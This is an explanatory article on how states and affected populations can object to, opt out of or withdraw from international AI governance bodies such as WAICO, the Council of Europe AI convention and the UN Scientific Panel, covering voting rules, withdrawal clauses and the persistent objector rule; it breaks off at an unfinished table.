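# How states and populations can object to, opt out of or leave international AI governance bodies

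## International AI bodies and the ways to disagree with them

An international AI governance body is an organisation, panel or forum that states set up together to study, discuss or regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Existing bodies are mostly new and have little power. Researchers, companies and politicians have proposed stronger ones, including an agency that could forbid a country to build certain AI systems. Such a body will eventually do something that one of its members thinks is wrong, or that harms people who have no seat in it. States have faced this problem in bodies that manage fish stocks, trade and nuclear materials, and have developed legal ways to block a decision, stay outside it, undo it or leave the body.

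### How states create a body and give it power

States usually create an international body by treaty. Negotiators agree on a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it under its own constitution, often after a vote in parliament. Signing mostly signals intent, while ratifying makes the state a party, which is bound by the treaty and, if the treaty creates an organisation, is a member of it. The treaty normally enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is partway through this process. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and China became the first to ratify it that November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar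 criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

Much of any treaty consists of promises about the parties' own conduct. Some treaties also delegate authority, giving an international body power to decide or act for states. Parties to an AI treaty make a commitment when they promise to report dangerous incidents, but they delegate if they let a committee determine which incidents count as dangerous. Bradley and Kelley (2008) make this distinction in *The Concept of International Delegation*. By their definition, the annual G7 summits involve almost no delegation, because the leaders grant the group no authority in advance. A committee that includes every party to the treaty can still hold delegated authority, since it may be able to outvote any one of them. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found delegation in almost half of all international agreements, most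 often for settling disputes.

Scholars disagree about whether delegation is revocable by definition. Büthe's (2007) review of *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* reports that the book's editors define delegation as a revocable grant of power. Bradley and Kelley leave revocability out of their definition and treat it as varying from bodies a state can quit at once to bodies it can hardly quit at all. The political scientist Brown, in an article on measuring delegation, holds that no delegation is permanent and that retracting it is only more or less difficult. On that view, the main questions about any AI body are how difficult it would be to take power back and who could manage it.

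Citizens delegate authority to a legislature, the legislature to a government, and the government to the international body, which may delegate in turn to its own staff or a contractor. The legal writers Guzman and Landsidle describe the democratic objection that each added delegation moves decisions farther from the people they affect. The term "affected party" therefore means any member state, non-member state or population on which a body's decisions have serious effects.

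### Recommendations and binding decisions

A state can ignore a recommendation without breaking any law, but if it ignores a binding decision, it breaches an international obligation and other states may hold it responsible. Two of the best-known international texts on AI are recommendations, one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and one from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, count it among the first binding measures on AI.

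A state often consents to a body's binding decisions once, when it joins, and may later be bound by a decision it opposed. Two thirds of the UN's members, if they include the five permanent members of the Security Council, can amend the UN Charter for all members. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

A binding decision is not always enforceable. Judgments of the International Court of Justice bind the states in the case, but the court cannot enforce them itself, and Bradley and Kelley wrote in 2008 that the Security Council had never done so on its behalf. Recommendations, in turn, can gain legal force through another agreement. No state has to adopt the food standards issued by the Codex Alimentarius Commission, but a World Trade Organization agreement requires a state with stricter rules than the Codex to justify them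 scientifically. The European Union lost a dispute over hormones in beef on this point. A government that didn't object to an AI standard because it was "only voluntary" could face the same problem if a trade agreement later referred to it.

### AI bodies in order of power

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them by function into seven models. Sorting the institutions by how much power they have is more useful to a state that expects to disagree with one some day.

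Scientific advisory bodies have the least power to bind states. One proposed body, a Commission on Frontier AI, would set out a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. A government that disliked its report could ignore it or commission another. Even so, the commission's proposers worry that governments would politicise it, which suggests that a report can matter without binding anyone.

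Discussion forums bring governments together but give them little to decide. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for two days in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its first round ended with an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that open membership gives the forum legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder.

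A cooperation body runs joint projects and shares out benefits. WAICO is the current example. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that, according to its host government, WAICO will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in poorer countries. Such a body's power comes mainly from its budget. A member that falls out with it may lose training, equipment or access, even if no one has given that member an order.

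Standards bodies write technical rules, and certifiers attest that a company or product meets them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. Auditors can certify companies against it. Neither organisation was created by treaty, but states can make private standards legally binding. The European Union did this in accounting when it required companies to follow the rules of a privately funded standards board.

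Inspection goes further, because it puts foreign officials on a state's territory. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI called for a similar authority that could inspect the most capable AI systems and require audits. An inspected state may have little say. Under the treaty banning landmines, for example, a majority of the parties present and voting can authorise a fact-finding mission, and the state must, within some limits, let it in.

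Control over AI development is the strongest power proposed for international AI bodies, and none has it today. Villalobos and Maas list proposals for an "AI development convention" with strict safety rules for some kinds of development, and for worldwide moratoria on particular types of system.

An international body's authority can grow after states join it. Bradley and Kelley name three ways this happens: the parties amend the treaty, the body interprets its mandate more broadly, or technology makes the subject more important. The last seems especially likely in AI. A state that joins a standards body with modest authority may find ten years later that the standards determine which of its companies can export. It will then depend on whatever rights of dissent it negotiated at the start.

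### Why stronger bodies need better ways out

Bradley and Kelley argue that the drawbacks of delegation for a state grow with the legal effect of the body's decisions and with the body's independence. A body is more independent when its mandate is vague, its funding does not depend on members' goodwill, it can act without a given state's agreement, and states find it hard to leave. The drawbacks also grow when the subject touches national security or matters that states have traditionally regulated at home. An AI inspectorate would rate high on most of these factors, while a scientific panel would rate high on few. The greater the drawbacks, the stronger the case for giving members a way to contest or escape decisions.

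The same rule can constrain two states to very different degrees. Bradley and Kelley observe that the Dominican Republic, in joining the IAEA, may in theory accept the same limits on nuclear weapons as Iran, but it had neither the means nor the wish to build any. Similarly, a cap on the largest AI training runs, the computations that produce new models, would barely constrain a country with no large data centres but would greatly constrain the United States or China. The states with the most reason to want a way out are therefore likely to be the ones whose membership matters most.

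Exit rights create a problem for anyone designing an international AI governance body. States delegate monitoring and enforcement partly to make their promises believable. Each can give something up because an outside body will notice if the others cheat. If members can leave easily, those promises become less believable. As a body gains power, its members have more need of a way to leave, but each departure does more damage to those who stay.

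### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm or an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). One of his starting points was the Nigerian state railway, which kept performing badly although its customers could switch to lorries. Competition did not push the managers to improve, because it drew off the customers who would have complained loudest and public money covered the losses. Hirschman saw a similar risk in state schools, which lose their most effective critics if the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools.

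According to Hirschman, easy exit can weaken voice because members who can leave are less willing to argue. But their arguments count for more when they do, since an organisation has reason to listen to a member who could really leave and whose departure would hurt it.

The force of a state's threat to leave an international AI body, or to stay out of it, depends on what the state could obtain on its own. A country that can train its own models and buy its own chips can make a strong threat, but if a country relies on the body for computing power, its right to withdraw may carry little weight in a negotiation. Leaving is also harder when membership of one institution is tied to another. It is difficult to leave the European Court of Human Rights because the court comes with membership of the Council of Europe, whereas the United States could withdraw from a free-standing protocol on consular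 disputes in 2005 with much less trouble. States can also put pressure on a body without leaving it, as the United States did in the 1990s when it withheld its UN dues to press for reform.

### Six devices

The legal devices open to a dissenter differ in who may use them, when, and with what result.

A **recorded objection** puts a member's disagreement on file while the decision goes ahead. A **veto** lets one member stop a decision from being adopted. A body that works by consensus adopts a decision without a vote if no member formally objects. In such a body, a formal objection has much the same effect as a veto, unless the rules then allow a vote.

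An **opt-out** is a right to remain a member without being bound by a particular rule or field of rules. A state can sometimes secure one when it joins a treaty by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some of the treaty's terms for that state. The Council of Europe's AI convention has an article on reservations, according to the contents list of the Council's report on it. Other treaties use tacit acceptance, under which a new rule binds every state that does not object by a deadline. A framework convention lays down general duties and leaves the detail to later protocols, so a state can join the main treaty and decline a protocol.

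An **override** is a power to set aside a decision the body has already made. It usually belongs to the members acting together, or to a court or a higher organ.

**Withdrawal** is when a state unilaterally ends its membership or its obligations under a treaty. Most withdrawal clauses set a notice period between the announcement and the date withdrawal takes effect. Some arms treaties have a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A survival clause keeps some obligations in force for a time after the state has left.

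**Expiry** happens under a sunset clause, which ends a rule, mandate or treaty on a set date unless the parties renew it.

An **outside complaint** is a challenge by an affected party that has no vote in the body. Its effect depends on who may bring it. For instance, only states can bring disputes before the International Court of Justice, while the European Court of Human Rights also hears complaints from private persons.

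| Device | Who can use it | When | What happens to the decision | What happens to the user's membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded objection or veto | A member with a seat in the organ that decides; a veto only if the rules grant one | Before or at adoption | After an objection it stands, and usually binds the objector too; a veto stops it for everyone | Nothing |
| Opt-out | A member acting alone | On joining, or by a deadline after adoption | It binds the others but not the user | It continues, with fewer obligations |
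| Override | Usually the members together, or a court or higher organ | After adoption | It loses force, normally for everyone | Nothing |
| Withdrawal | A party acting alone | When the treaty allows, with effect after any notice period | It stands for those who remain; some of the leaver's duties may survive | It ends |
| Expiry | Nobody has to act; opponents need only prevent renewal | On a date the parties set in advance | It lapses for everyone | It continues if a rule or mandate lapses, and ends if the treaty does |
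| Outside complaint | Any affected party that the procedure admits | Usually after the decision | It stands unless the body or a court changes it | Nothing; the user may never have been a member |

### One order, six responses

Suppose sixty states have a treaty limiting the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. The treaty's inspectorate finds that a data centre in one member state has exceeded the limit and orders that state to shut it down. A council of fifteen members must confirm the order. The state says the inspectors' measurements are wrong.

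If the host state sits on the council and holds a veto, it can block the order, as any other veto holder could block an order against itself. If it has only an ordinary vote, it can record its objection but must comply if it is outvoted. A veto would not help it under a stricter treaty that required a permit before a data centre could open, because the state would need the body's approval and a veto can only block decisions. The permanent members of the Security Council are in this position when they want authorisation to use force.

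The host state would have to opt out before the order arrives, because by then the deadline has probably passed. If it had objected in time when the parties lowered the computing limit, the inspectors could hold it only to the old limit.

The host state could next ask the assembly of all sixty members to override the council. If an override requires two thirds of the members, or forty votes, the host state would need thirty-nine others to vote with it. The data centre would stay shut down while the state sought those votes, unless the treaty suspended the order.

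The host state could also withdraw. With a twelve-month notice period, the order would bind it for another year, and a survival clause might keep the case open longer. After that, it may restart the machines, and the other fifty-nine states lose their right to inspect. If those states depend on the host's participation, announcing the withdrawal may be enough to bring them back to negotiations, an example of Hirschman's credible threat of exit.

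If the inspectorate's power to close data centres was granted for ten years and expires in eight months, the host state may prefer to stall. If renewal requires consensus, that state can end the power for all sixty members by refusing to agree, without anyone deciding who was right about the measurements.

None of these five routes is open to a hospital in a neighbouring non-member state that runs its diagnostic software from the data centre. If the treaty allows for complaints, the hospital can file one and ask for a delay or compensation. People who live near the site and want it to stay shut have no better options. If their government withdraws to switch the data centre back on, the inspectorate that ordered the closure may no longer have the authority to hear them.

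## What existing AI bodies allow a dissenting state to do

No AI body can order a country to close a data centre today, so a government that disagrees with one faces a milder problem than the host state in the invented treaty. Its options depend on the body's founding text. WAICO will have members, a budget and a voting rule. The Council of Europe's convention on AI creates legal duties but very little organisation. The UN has a Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and neither can impose duties on anyone.

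### Joining WAICO, or not

WAICO does not legally exist yet. Its founding agreement enters into force after three ratifications under Article 15, according to a commentary by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The standing committee of China's parliament approved ratification on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily [北京日报], *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). No other state appears to have ratified the agreement by early December, which would leave it two ratifications short.

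Signatures have come faster. After the original 29, Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November a ministry spokesman was counting 38 "founding members", according to *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Legally, signatories are not yet members, so a government that has changed its mind since July can decline to ratify without invoking an exit clause, serving a notice period or paying anything.

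Article 10 opens membership to every state and sets no criteria, although the Council approves applications. The Council makes decisions, and the only other organ, a Secretariat, carries them out. A member that loses a vote has no court or higher assembly to appeal to, so it can only ask the Council to reverse its decision under the same voting rule.

WAICO seems to have little power over its members. Article 3 confines it to civilian AI and gives it functions such as matching supply with demand among members, sharing good practice, and aligning strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks the Council might one day issue legally binding principles without a new treaty. That seems doubtful, because an international organisation normally needs clear wording in its treaty before it can bind members on domestic matters, and "align" and "promote" do not clearly give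 it that power. The Council will, however, decide WAICO's own affairs, including its budget, its chairperson and the admission of new members.

### Counting votes in the WAICO Council

Under Article 7, a plenary session of the Council needs a quorum of at least two-thirds of all members, and members first try to reach consensus. If they fail "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. One objector can therefore force a vote but cannot block a decision alone. The rules of procedure will presumably settle who declares the efforts exhausted, which matters because an objector who can prolong the search for consensus for a year has close to a veto during that year.

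In UN practice, "present and voting" means members that vote yes or no. Members that abstain count towards the quorum but not towards the two-thirds majority. If WAICO follows this practice, a proposal passes when the yes votes are at least twice the no votes, and the quorum determines how few states can pass it.

With 29 members, two-thirds is 19.33, so the quorum is 20. If exactly 20 members attend and all of them vote, a decision needs 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.33, and seven votes against defeat it. Magliveras gives 13 as the winning number, which would be right if 19 members attended, but 19 is below the quorum. The table gives the results for three possible sizes of WAICO, assuming everyone present votes.

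| Members | Quorum | Votes to carry at bare quorum | Votes to block at bare quorum | Votes to carry at full attendance | Votes to block at full attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 26 | 13 |

Opponents can also block a decision by staying away. If ten of 29 members boycott a session, or 13 of 38, the Council has no quorum. The same number of no votes would defeat a proposal at full attendance, but when attendance is low, absence is much more effective. If 20 of 29 members plan to attend, 14 in favour of a proposal and six against, the six will lose if they all vote no. If one of them stays away instead, the Council cannot decide anything. This only delays the decision, because the majority can call another session and bring in some of the nine members who had not planned to attend the first.

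An abstention is the weakest form of dissent. Suppose all 38 members attend and 18 vote yes, ten vote no and ten abstain. The proposal fails because the yes votes are fewer than twice the no votes. If one opponent abstains instead, it passes by 18 to nine. For a government lobbying for the proposal, turning a no into an abstention helps as much as gaining two new supporters, and is probably easier to ask of a country that hopes for training or equipment. Read literally, the rule sets no minimum number of yes votes, so if 26 members were present and 25 abstained, a single yes vote would carry the decision.

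Magliveras warns that a three-member WAICO could take decisions with one member in favour, which would turn it into a bilateral arrangement. But one vote is enough only if every other member present abstains. If two members attend and both vote, they have to agree. If all three attend and vote, any two can outvote the third, even if the third is China.

WAICO's Council has to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations and set the scale of contributions. If three members do this before the others ratify, states that join later will need a two-thirds majority to change any of it. A signatory that expects to disagree with its partners therefore has some reason to ratify early.

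Later on, a dissenting state's main protection is having other members vote with it. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, an office that represents European standards bodies in China, lists 37 signatories: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. If all 37 ratified, the African members voting together could defeat any proposal, even at full attendance. The seven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, would need six more votes to do the same. The 16 Asian members, including China, could not pass a proposal alone unless other members abstained or counted toward the quorum but then missed the vote.

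### Paying for WAICO and leaving it

A member can withdraw under Article 17 by giving written notice and naming a date at least one year ahead. A member that gave notice on 1 March 2028 would stay in until at least 1 March 2029 and would presumably keep its vote until then. Withdrawal does not cancel obligations that arose under the agreement, most obviously financial ones, so the member would owe its contributions for that year and any arrears. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the system of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also take a member's level of development and capacity to pay into account.

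Article 9 also lets WAICO accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. Outside contributions must not distort the organisation's purposes, and the Council must approve them. The same third of the votes that can defeat a policy can therefore block a donation, which could matter to members who worry about an AI company funding the body that recommends AI standards. But outside money also weakens dissenters' leverage, because a member's threat to leave and stop paying is less effective if a company or a rich government can replace its contributions.

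Magliveras expects that some members may consider withdrawing if the number of ratifications stays low. That would be reasonable for a small state if the organisation had too few members to justify the fee.

### The Council of Europe convention

Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, a state gets most of its freedom when it joins. Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party must address the risks and impacts of their AI, either by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI or by taking "other appropriate measures". The party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time.

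Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three declarations. Norway undertakes to apply the convention's chapters to private actors. Ukraine promises other appropriate measures but does not specify any. The European Union will use its AI Act, which it had already adopted in 2024, to apply the chapters to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

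A government that dislikes the rules for companies can follow Ukraine's wording and change little at home. It must still act in line with the convention's object and purpose, and it cannot use the choice to avoid its other human rights obligations. But the word "appropriate" gives governments wide discretion, and the convention has no court to rule on what it means. A conference of the parties can make recommendations, and the parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

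National security gives them a second way to stay outside the rules. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided they respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. Each government is the first to judge what counts as national security. An interior ministry that uses AI to screen travellers, for example, might classify that as either policing or national security.

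Because the text already gives parties so much choice, the negotiators could be strict about reservations, and no party can exclude an article merely because it disagrees with it. Article 34 allows only one reservation, for federal states whose constitutions divide powers between central and regional governments. Canada, Switzerland and the United States have signed and might want to use it.

A party can leave at any time under Article 35 by "denouncing" the convention, the usual treaty word for withdrawing. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a party whose notice reached the Council on 10 March would be out on 1 July. A state could leave this binding convention in about a third of the time it would need to leave WAICO, which has little power to bind anyone. This is probably because WAICO has a budget and projects to plan, while the convention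 mostly governs what each party does at home.

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe. Magliveras's remark that nobody had ratified was already out of date when he wrote it. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member of the Council, so four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from members. No signatory can denounce the convention until it enters into force.

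The EU has ratified the convention, and under EU law the agreements it concludes bind its 27 member states. If a member's government came to oppose the convention, it could not denounce the EU's commitment by itself and would have to persuade its partners. Georgia, the only state to have signed both the convention and the WAICO agreement, has more freedom and could ratify either, both or neither.

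### The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set up the UN's two AI bodies, the Panel and the Dialogue, in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. The Panel reviews research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and writes an annual summary report, meant to inform policy without prescribing it. It presents its work to governments and others at the Dialogue. The co-chairs of the Dialogue's second round are to consult governments on common priorities. Their conclusions will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Magliveras notes that neither body can produce binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

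States cannot withdraw from the Panel because its 40 members are individuals serving in a personal capacity. A government that objects to the Panel can vote against their appointment, ignore their reports or stay away from the Dialogue. To get rid of the Panel, a government would need a majority in the Assembly, either to abolish it or to reject the list of members for the next term. The United Nations record gives the first term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

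The United States voted against the first list of Panel members, which the Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Paraguay also voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres called the Panel "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI". The American vote had no effect on the Panel's mandate or membership. It made the objection public, but also showed how little support the United States had. One delegate said she regretted that there had been a vote at all.

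### The vote of November 2026

A much closer vote came nine months later in the Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and development questions before the full Assembly considers their drafts. Russia had proposed a resolution that affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development and also dealt with support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release.

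The opponents gave different reasons. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no.

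Russia replied that its draft created no duplicate processes. Its deputy UN representative, Dmitry Chumakov, told Russian media that AI should not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies. He described the draft's supporters as states that want a digital future without dictation from certain countries and corporations (Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*). Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful part in making AI and writing its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue.

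Most of the objections on record in November concerned the wording of the draft or the way Russia had brought it forward, so the 57 votes were not all rejections of UN work on AI. Only two states had opposed the Panel's membership in February, and Spain, an EU country, had helped to negotiate the resolution that created the Panel. States' reasons for abstaining were just as mixed. Zambia, which has signed the WAICO agreement, abstained because developing countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

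The 79 supporters were fewer than half of the 183 states that took part, but the draft passed because the committee requires only more yes votes than no votes. Under WAICO's rule, the same draft would have failed, because it would have needed at least 114 votes in favour to pass against 57 opponents.

Dissent has few consequences in the Second Committee, so it is common. The committee approved 13 texts in the same round, 12 of them by recorded vote. The United States opposed a resolution on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran, and the resolution passed by 179 votes to three. With so many recorded votes, observers learn little from a no vote until the government explains it.

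### American refusals

American support for international AI governance has fallen since 2024. In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened, and later that year it voted for a UN resolution on military AI. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration of the AI summit in Paris. Later in 2025 the United States voted against a similar military resolution, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States also opposed a second resolution on military AI in the same session. The votes against the Panel's members and Russia's draft followed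 in 2026.

The United States has dissented only by voting against the resolutions and declining to sign other documents. It did not have to withdraw from anything, because it had not ratified the convention and the resolutions did not bind it. It remains a member of the Assembly that adopted them. Its signature on the convention still stands, and a later administration could send the convention to the Senate.

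Russia, by comparison, opposed the military resolutions in 2025 but proposed its own text on AI and development a year later, and it has signed the WAICO agreement. Russia seems to object to particular subjects and sponsors, while the stated American objection is to global governance of AI as such. A narrower mandate might therefore win Russia over, but no change of wording will satisfy a government that does not want the institution to exist.

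### Leaving a body that cannot bind

If the Panel only writes reports and the Council of WAICO only coordinates, a state can disregard both and remain a member in good standing, so it has little need to leave. On this view, exit rights are a problem for the stronger institutions that people have proposed, and the disputes of 2025 and 2026 are mostly symbolic.

The United States responds that weak bodies are a first step towards strong ones. Mandates do grow, but a General Assembly resolution cannot create an inspectorate with power over American companies. That would take a treaty, or a decision of the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The United States could refuse at that point, and having attended the Dialogue would not weaken its legal position. It could still lose political ground, since texts that other states have repeated for years tend to become the starting point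 for negotiations. The EU raised a similar but more modest concern about the Russian draft, which was that a non-binding text could prejudge a discussion that had not yet taken place.

Technical standards and access to markets can bind states in practice. Voluntary food standards acquired legal weight through trade law, as the dispute over hormones in beef showed, and AI standards could come to bind states by a similar route, or without any treaty. WAICO's members might agree to align their standards, and their ministries might then buy only systems that meet them, so local companies would build to the same specification. A member that had voted no would be free to use something else, but its systems might no longer work with its neighbours'. SESEC asks whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". It notes that most of the 37 signatories have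 limited technical capacity, and cites a Chinese estimate that the group covers nearly half of the world's territory and population. Exporters outside WAICO would therefore have a strong reason to follow its members' standards, even though their own governments had no vote on them.

This is still a forecast, as WAICO has adopted no standards and its members include countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa that also trade heavily with Europe and the United States. The EU's AI Act is a firmer example, because it applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they come from. A Kenyan or American developer who wants European customers must comply, even though Kenya has not signed the Council of Europe's convention and the United States has signed but not ratified it. If the United States withdrew its signature, the American developer's duties in Europe would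 not change.

The reply is therefore right about the pressure, but that pressure does not make a right to leave more valuable. In these cases it comes from customers, suppliers or a trade agreement, and a state that quits the standard-setting body still has to deal with them. It also gives up its vote on the next version of the standard. The useful rights for such a state are those it can exercise while members are still drafting. To use them, it needs a seat, enough allies to make up a third of the votes, and staff who understand the technical text. A state that does not want to join WAICO can ask for observer status, which the Council may grant to any non-member. That might let it follow the drafting, but observers do not count towards the third.

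## Voting against, consensus and veto

A state with a seat in an international body can vote against a decision, refuse to join a consensus or, if the rules allow, cast a veto. Only a veto reliably blocks a decision, though people often call all three "blocking". A state that votes no and loses has only recorded its dissent. If a state withholds consensus, the outcome depends on the rules and the chair.

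### Adopting a decision over an objection

Consensus requires less agreement than unanimity, because a government that disagrees with a text can let it pass by not objecting. It can also join the consensus and read out a statement listing the parts it does not accept.

In 2002 Australia objected to principles on invasive species that the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity were negotiating. The president of the meeting offered to record Australia's reservations in the report, but the Australian delegate maintained his formal objection. The president then closed the debate and declared the decision adopted without a vote, according to *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Australia questioned whether this was legal, and a footnote recorded that it had done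 so. At the climate talks in Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted decisions in much the same way despite Bolivia's objection.

Neither chair could have called a vote, because the parties to the biodiversity and climate conventions had never agreed what majority a substantive decision should need and had left that rule out of their procedures. Under a strict reading of consensus, every party therefore had a veto, but both chairs chose a looser reading. WAICO's Council avoids this problem because its members can decide by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. In a body without that option, a lone objector's ability to block a decision depends on how cautious the chair is and how many others would support the objection. A chair seems very unlikely to override an objection from the United States or China the way one overrode Bolivia's.

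### What a recorded objection achieves in law

An objection can reduce a decision's legal weight even if it fails to stop the decision. If all the parties to a treaty agree on what a term means, courts take that agreement into account when they interpret the treaty. The International Law Commission concludes that a decision adopted over a party's objection does not count as such an agreement, although a court may still consult it as a secondary aid to interpretation. A state that suspects a treaty body of stretching its mandate therefore has a reason to object even when it knows it cannot stop the decision.

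A state can also accept a decision and limit its use as a precedent. In 2011 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste settled how many ratifications an amendment needed. Japan agreed, but asked for the report to record that it had accepted the method of counting "only in this particular instance".

Recorded dissent also matters in customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. A UN resolution cannot create such a rule by itself, but it can be evidence that states accept one, and negative votes and abstentions can be evidence that they do not. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that a series of resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal had drawn too many negative votes and abstentions to establish a customary rule.

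Governments often give a short statement of their reasons, called an explanation of vote. Ireland's explanation of the EU's vote against Russia's AI draft in November 2026 was about timing and procedure, so a court could hardly read it as a denial that some rule on AI exists. Delegations usually give these explanations in committee and do not repeat them in the full General Assembly, so the committee's records are the first place to look for a government's position on an AI resolution.

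### The persistent objector

An emerging customary rule never forms if enough states object to it, but if only a few object, it can form and bind states that never agreed to it. Under the persistent objector rule, a state that opposed the customary rule from early on is exempt for as long as it keeps objecting.

Green's *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission* lists five strict conditions for a persistent objector: the state must object openly, do so repeatedly, never contradict itself, start before the rule has formed and continue afterwards. Statements are enough without action. Acting against a rule without stating an objection does not count, and staying silent can defeat the state's claim if other governments would have expected a protest. The International Law Commission leaves open whether a state can exempt itself by objecting to the most basic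 norms, such as the ban on genocide.

American policy on military AI shows how easily a government could fail the consistency test. If a customary rule ever grew out of the UN's resolutions on the subject, other governments could answer American objections by citing the American vote in favour in 2024. An objection would also have to address the particular duty the rule imposed, such as keeping a human in charge of a weapon, and the American complaint about "centralized control" does not.

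Some lawyers doubt that the persistent objector rule exists. A substantial minority of the International Law Commission's members thought that state practice did not support it, and the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato wrote in 2014 that no state had ever invoked it. Maurice Mendelson, however, had found "quite a wealth" of examples in 1998. Green, who spent six years studying the practice, rejects D'Amato's claim but concedes that states do not use the rule very much. Switzerland told the Commission that it accepts the rule but has never relied on it.

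The persistent objector rule requires a state to object for years, which makes better sense as a test of how much the state cares than as protection for the principle that states are bound only by law they have consented to. Defenders of the rule often cite that principle, but Green points out that one clear refusal would then be enough. Many states fail the test or give up. Several governments opposed the 12-mile limit for territorial waters while it was emerging, but dropped their objections as part of a wider deal on the law of the sea.

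The exemption covers only customary international law. A state that has joined a treaty and lost a binding vote under it is not exempt from the decision just because it objected consistently.

### Weighted votes and blocking minorities

Voting is unweighted when each member has one vote and weighted when members have different numbers of votes, usually based on what they pay or how large their economies are. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, cites a study of 266 organisations founded since 1944. About 45 per cent of them used majority voting with equal votes, 35 per cent required unanimity and 20 per cent used weighted voting.

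A supermajority is a voting threshold above half, and a blocking minority is a group large enough to stop a proposal from reaching it. When a proposal needs *q* of *T* total votes, its opponents can block it if they hold more than *T* − *q* votes.

Suppose five states build a computing centre for AI research. State A pays 40 per cent of the cost, B 25, C 15, D 12 and E 8. They could vote as equals or in proportion to what they pay. In the table, all five states vote for or against.

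| Voting rule | Votes needed | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
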